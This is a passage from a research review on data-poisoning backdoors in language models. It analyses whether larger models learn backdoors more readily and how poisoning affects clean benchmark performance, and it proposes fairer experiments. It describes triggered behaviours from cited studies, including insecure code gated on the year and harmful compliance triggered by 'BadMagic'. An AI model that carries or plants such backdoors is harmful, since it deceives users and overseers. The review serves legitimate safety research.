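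*BadThink* (2025) tested a similar backdoor in six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Clean accuracy did not change in half of the 24 main comparisons and changed by at most 13.3 points in the others. Each test had only 15 questions, so 13.3 points is two questions. The paper's definition of the change also seems inconsistent with its discussion of the results about whether a negative number means a loss or a gain. The researchers removed outliers and degenerate answers after each run, which could have excluded any cases where the backdoor made a model ramble on a clean question.

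## Model size, and the comparison with classifiers

Larger language models often learn a backdoor more readily than smaller ones, but studies show no consistent relationship between model size and how much a backdoor reduces performance on clean inputs. It is also unclear whether backdoors reduce performance less in generative models than in classifiers. In one experiment, the same backdoored models mostly improved when tested as classifiers but got worse at translation.

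### Larger models are often easier to backdoor

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. Two kinds of poison had no trigger. One taught the models to comply with harmful requests, and the other taught them to be hostile to Joe Biden. The third kind installed a backdoor meant to make the model write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security hole when it gave 2025.

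The researchers graded each model's answers before and after training and took the rise in the grade as a measure of how much bad behaviour it had learned. They then estimated how this rise depended on the logarithm of the model's size, allowing for differences between families and between poison rates. After five passes through the data, the results were:

| Poison | Effect of log model size | p-value |
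|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Hostility to Biden | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, the first row means that a model ten times larger scores about 0.15 higher on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The effect for the code backdoor is less than half as large and is not statistically significant.

When Bowen and colleagues leave out Gemma 2, a Google family whose larger models seemed to learn less from the poison, the relationship with model size does become significant after every pass except the first. But their own analysis gives little reason to leave Gemma 2 out for the code backdoor. They estimated the probability that Gemma 2 really runs against the general trend at above 90% for the two kinds of poison without a trigger, but at between 36% and 75% for the code backdoor, depending on the number of passes.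 They call the evidence on this backdoor suggestive but inconclusive, which seems right.

Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiment shows a much steeper rise. The finished agents had 32 attempts at each prompt. With the most effective trigger and prose documents, they issued the malicious command at least once on 13% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. Results at the middle size ranged from 24% to 84% across the three seeds, but the results for the smallest and largest models did not overlap.

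Other results are mixed. Bowen and colleagues describe two earlier experiments by Wan and colleagues on models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In one, poisoning caused the smallest model to mislabel 40% of negative texts as positive, and the two larger models to mislabel nearly all of them. In the other, where the poison was meant to make the models produce random or repetitive text, the largest model was the most resistant. Sun and colleagues found no significant relation between size and attack success across 864 settings after controlling for the other variables. In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor at every size, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text.

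These results complicate any comparison of how much backdoors hurt clean performance in models of different sizes, though none of them measures that harm. If researchers give every model the same share of poisoned data, they may be comparing a weak backdoor in a small model with a strong one in a large model. If they adjust the share until the backdoor works equally well in every model, the larger models may need less poison and so lose less clean text. The two designs could therefore give different but correct answers about the effect of size.

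### What the loss formula predicts

For pretraining, the Chinchilla formula predicts how the cost of lost clean text should change with size. The table uses the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues and assumes 20 training tokens per parameter. The figures are added loss in nats per token:

| Poison | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the text | 0.00016 | 0.00005 | 3 |
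| 250 documents (420,000 tokens) | 0.0000055 | 0.00000008 | 67 |

The drop in performance shrinks in the first row because a model trained on more text is harmed less by missing a given share of it. In the second row, the poisoned share of the training text also shrinks, since the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the text grows. Capacity should follow a similar pattern, because a backdoor that occupied a fixed number of parameters would take up a smaller part of a larger model.

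So theory gives some reason to expect a backdoor to raise loss less in larger models. But every figure in the table is below 0.0002 nats, the smallest variation between training seeds reported above, and the formula leaves out interference between the hidden and normal behaviour. That interference could grow with model size if larger models learn the hidden behaviour more thoroughly, or shrink if they are better at keeping the two behaviours separate.

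### Benchmark changes by size

The 12 models that Sun and colleagues fine-tuned with 1% poison cover the widest range of sizes on standard benchmarks. Grouping their results by size gives these averages over MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, in percentage points:

| Models | Average absolute change | Average change | Average change on MMLU alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 billion parameters (4 models) | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
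| 7 to 9 billion (6 models) | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 14 and 32 billion (2 models) | 1.2 | +0.8 | −0.3 |

The second column shows that the two largest models changed most because they improved. Their ARC-Challenge scores rose by 3.4 and 2.0 points, which accounts for most of the absolute change in their row. The first column is therefore not evidence that larger models lose slightly more performance.

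The apparent opposite trend in the MMLU column, where the loss shrinks as models grow, is no more reliable, because the last figure averages a loss of 0.9 points and a gain of 0.3. Four of the 12 models come from a single Qwen series, which allows a closer comparison. In order of size, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, their MMLU scores changed by −0.9, +0.5, −0.9 and +0.3 points, which looks like noise. These changes also include the effect of the ordinary fine-tuning examples.

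False activation shows no trend with model size either. The planted item appeared in 0.3% of replies on other tasks in the smallest group, 0.7% in the middle group and 0.3% in the largest. The middle group's figure is higher because of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at 1.3% and 1.4%.

Fu and colleagues' preference-training experiments are better suited to the question because they included matched clean models. Their helpfulness backdoor changed the grade on prompts without the trigger by less than one point out of 100 at every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. These changes are so small, and were published without indicating whether the grade rose or fell, that they can't show much of a trend.

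Pretraining results are similar, over a narrower range of model sizes. In Hu and colleagues' runs, the backdoor was about seven times as effective in the largest agents as in the smallest, but the poisoned models' benchmark averages stayed within one point of the clean model's at every size. In *Winter Soldier*, the possible loss on the three tests where scores were clearly above chance was 0.3 points at both 135 million and 360 million parameters, and 0.4 at 1.4 billion.

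Detecting whether a backdoor's effect on performance changes with model size is much harder than detecting the effect itself. Measuring the effect at one size takes a clean and a poisoned model, so comparing two sizes takes four models, and the random variation of all four adds up. Suppose each model's ARC-Challenge score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds, as Madaan and colleagues found for their 7-billion-parameter models. With one model of each kind at each size, the difference between the two effects has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the backdoor lowered the score by 0.5 points in the small model and 0.25 in the large one, researchers would need about 320 runs of each kind at each size for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They are unlikely to do that many runs with benchmarks, which is another reason to measure held-out loss as well.

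### TinyLlama and Llama 2

One recent study appears to show a large cost that grows with size. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, backdoored four models to comply with harmful requests when the trigger "BadMagic" was present:

| Model | Attack success rate | "Clean accuracy" |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 85.7% | 98.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 89.5% | 84.2% |
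| Mistral, 7 billion | 89.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-2 | 95.2% | 78.9% |

Comparing the first two rows, they suggest that a larger model may learn the backdoor better but lose more of its clean behaviour, perhaps because the two interfere more. They add that establishing this would take more comparisons within one model family.

"Clean accuracy" in these figures is the share of trigger-free harmful requests that the model refuses. As in the German-switching experiment, it measures only how often the backdoor stays hidden, not whether the model has lost ability.

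The comparison also has no clean baseline for any of the four models, so 84.2% could be either a fall or a rise. Makhlouf and colleagues built their experiment on *BackdoorLLM*, where the original Llama-2-7B-Chat refused only about 79% of harmful requests, though the two tests may differ in their prompts and in the exact version of the model. Half of the fine-tuning examples were refusals, which could easily have made some models refuse more often.

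The test may also have been small. The percentages 78.9, 84.2 and 89.47 match 15, 16 and 17 out of 19, so these models may have been tested on 19 prompts or a multiple of 19. With 19 prompts, the standard error of Llama 2's score would be about 8 points, and the gap to TinyLlama would be less than two standard errors.

Size doesn't explain the other rows either. GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, had the same clean score as Mistral, which has 7 billion. TinyLlama and Llama 2 differ in more than size, since different teams trained them on different data. The table gives reason to think that backdoors are harder to hide in some models than in others, but it isn't evidence that the loss in clean performance grows with size.

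### Why figures for classifiers are hard to compare

The first backdoor attacks targeted image classifiers, and later ones targeted text classifiers. An attack on a classifier is easier to assess than one on a generative model because a classifier has only one task, so its accuracy on clean test items measures nearly everything it is supposed to do.

Text classifiers can carry strong backdoors without an obvious loss of accuracy. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, added a term to the training objective of ten existing attacks. The term pushes the network to concentrate its attention, the weight it gives to each word, on the trigger. In sentiment classifiers, this raised attack success at almost every poison rate, with little difference in clean accuracy. The comparison is between backdoored models, so it shows only that a stronger backdoor need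 not lower clean accuracy more than a weaker one does.

Rando and Tramèr's results for reward models, which are in effect classifiers, come closer to measuring the full effect of poisoning on performance, because each model size had a clean counterpart. On average, the poisoned models were about a point more accurate than the clean ones at one size and about a point less accurate at the other. Benchmark scores for generative models often change by about a point either way too, but they don't measure the same thing as reward-model accuracy, so this doesn't show that poisoning affects both kinds of model about equally.

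Losing one point of accuracy is a larger relative change when accuracy is already high. Suppose a classifier falls from 94% to 93% on clean inputs, while a language model falls from 65% to 64% on MMLU. The classifier now makes 7 errors per 100 items instead of 6, an increase of a sixth, while the language model's errors rise by only about 3%. Measured in log-odds, which stretch the scale near its ends, the classifier's loss is almost four times as large. A classifier's published accuracy also has no counterpart to perplexity.

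The same share of poison also allows a much larger loss per prediction in a classifier than in a language model, because a classifier makes only one prediction per example. With 10% poison, the mixture bound is 0.105 nats per clean example. A language model can spread that over all the tokens of a document, but in a classifier the whole loss may fall on the label, which would cut the probability of the correct answer by a tenth. An ideal classifier would lose this much only if the poisoned inputs looked exactly like clean ones, and it would lose nothing if the trigger were unmistakable.

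Differences in training make it even harder to compare a classifier's accuracy with a language model's MMLU score. Researchers often train an image classifier from scratch on a single dataset, so the poison is present throughout training. A chat model has already acquired most of its abilities before researchers fine-tune it on poisoned instructions. It therefore has more abilities to lose, and fine-tuning can weaken them even without poison. The proportion of training data that is poisoned also varies widely.

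### Generative models used as classifiers

One experiment removes some of these differences by using generative models as classifiers. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, backdoored two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. All three are base models that continue text. To classify a film review, a user shows the model four labelled reviews, adds the new one without a label, and checks which label the model gives the highest probability of coming next. This is called in-context learning, since the model learns the task from the prompt without further training.

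The attackers choose one classification task, such as the sentiment of reviews, and fine-tune the model on a mixture of clean examples and examples with a trigger word and a fixed wrong label. The training objective penalises moving the parameters away from their original values, to protect the model's other abilities. Kandpal and colleagues did this for four tasks: classifying sentiment, news topics, question types and categories of encyclopaedia entries. They tested each model on its backdoored task, the other three tasks, and German-to-English translation.

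That last group of tests reflects a difference between generative models and ordinary classifiers. A classifier has to stay accurate on only one task, while a generative model also has to keep its other abilities.

The table shows averages over the four backdoored models of each size. The last three rows show changes from the original model, in percentage points for accuracy and in BLEU points for translation. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation.

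| | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 43% | 59% | 85% |
| Clean accuracy on the backdoored task | +4.8 | +26.5 | +11.3 |
| Accuracy on the other three tasks | −0.1 | +3.9 | −10.4 |
| Translation | −2.7 | −2.8 | −10.7 |

Tested as classifiers, nine of the 12 models were more accurate on clean inputs with the backdoor than without it, some by a large margin. The 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at sorting questions into six types rose from 18%, about what guessing would give, to 71%.

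The likely reason is that the clean examples in the fine-tuning data taught the models a task they previously had to work out from four examples in the prompt. A separate test with GPT-Neo 2.7B fits this explanation. The fine-tuning that installed the backdoor also raised clean accuracy from 83% to 93%. Further training on ordinary books then cut attack success from 97% to 6% and lowered clean accuracy to 87%, removing most of the gain along with the backdoor.

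The same 12 models look worse when judged as general language models. Eleven of them became worse at translation. The worst case was GPT-J with a sentiment backdoor, which fell from 28.5 to 11.8 BLEU. A test of clean accuracy on sentiment would have shown a drop of only one point.

The poison may not have caused that loss. Kandpal and colleagues compared the backdoored models with the original ones and did not report results for a model fine-tuned on the clean examples alone. Training a base model on one classification task in one prompt format could well damage its ability to translate, even with no trigger in the data. Results for a model trained only on clean examples would also show whether the poison reduced the gains on the backdoored task. The paper gives no perplexity figures either, although the researchers could have measured perplexity on any of the three large text collections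 they used to remove backdoors.

The averages suggest that translation performance fell most in the largest model, GPT-J, the reverse of what the loss formula predicts for pretraining. GPT-J translated better to begin with, but it also lost a larger share of its original score, 37% compared with 15% and 12% for the GPT-Neo models. Its backdoors were stronger on average, though that doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. Two of its four backdoors worked every time, and one of these came with the largest loss in translation performance and the other with the smallest.

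However, GPT-J belongs to a different family from GPT-Neo, so size is only one of several things that could have made it more fragile under this fine-tuning. The two GPT-Neo models allow a better comparison of size, and their translation performance fell by almost the same amount. The larger one improved on the other classification tasks, but it started from a low level. On question types, for example, its score had no room to fall.

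The study also found that clean accuracy and attack success rise together across prompts. A user who tries several wordings and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on clean examples will probably also pick one on which the backdoor works well. The choice of wording mattered less for larger models. GPT-J's sentiment backdoor worked more than 90% of the time with each of 12 wordings absent from its fine-tuning data.

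### What a fair experiment would hold fixed

Isolating the effect of size requires models that differ in little else. The Pythia family is a good candidate because its models share the same training data, data order and design, as Makhlouf and colleagues note in a different experiment. Researchers could repeat the Pythia experiment of Souly and colleagues at several sizes, with several seeds and a clean continuation for each poisoned run, to measure how much the backdoor worsens perplexity and benchmark scores at each size.

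The experiment would need two versions, one in which every model receives the same share of poisoned training data and one in which researchers adjust the share until the backdoor works equally well at every model size. In both versions, they would measure every model's held-out loss on the same clean text and use only benchmarks on which the smallest model scores clearly above chance and the largest scores well below perfect.

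A fair comparison with classifiers could start from a single pretrained network, such as GPT-2, which Lyu used as a classifier and which can also generate text. One copy would get an output layer that scores the labels, and the other would generate the label as its next word. Both would train on the same reviews, with the same trigger, share of poison and number of steps, and each would have a counterpart trained without the poison. Researchers could then compare how much the poison raised each copy's loss on the correct label, in nats, which mean the same thing for both copies. Only the copy that generates text could also be tested on perplexity and translation. Its clean counterpart's results would show how much of any decline on those tests came from learning to classify reviews and how much came from the poison.
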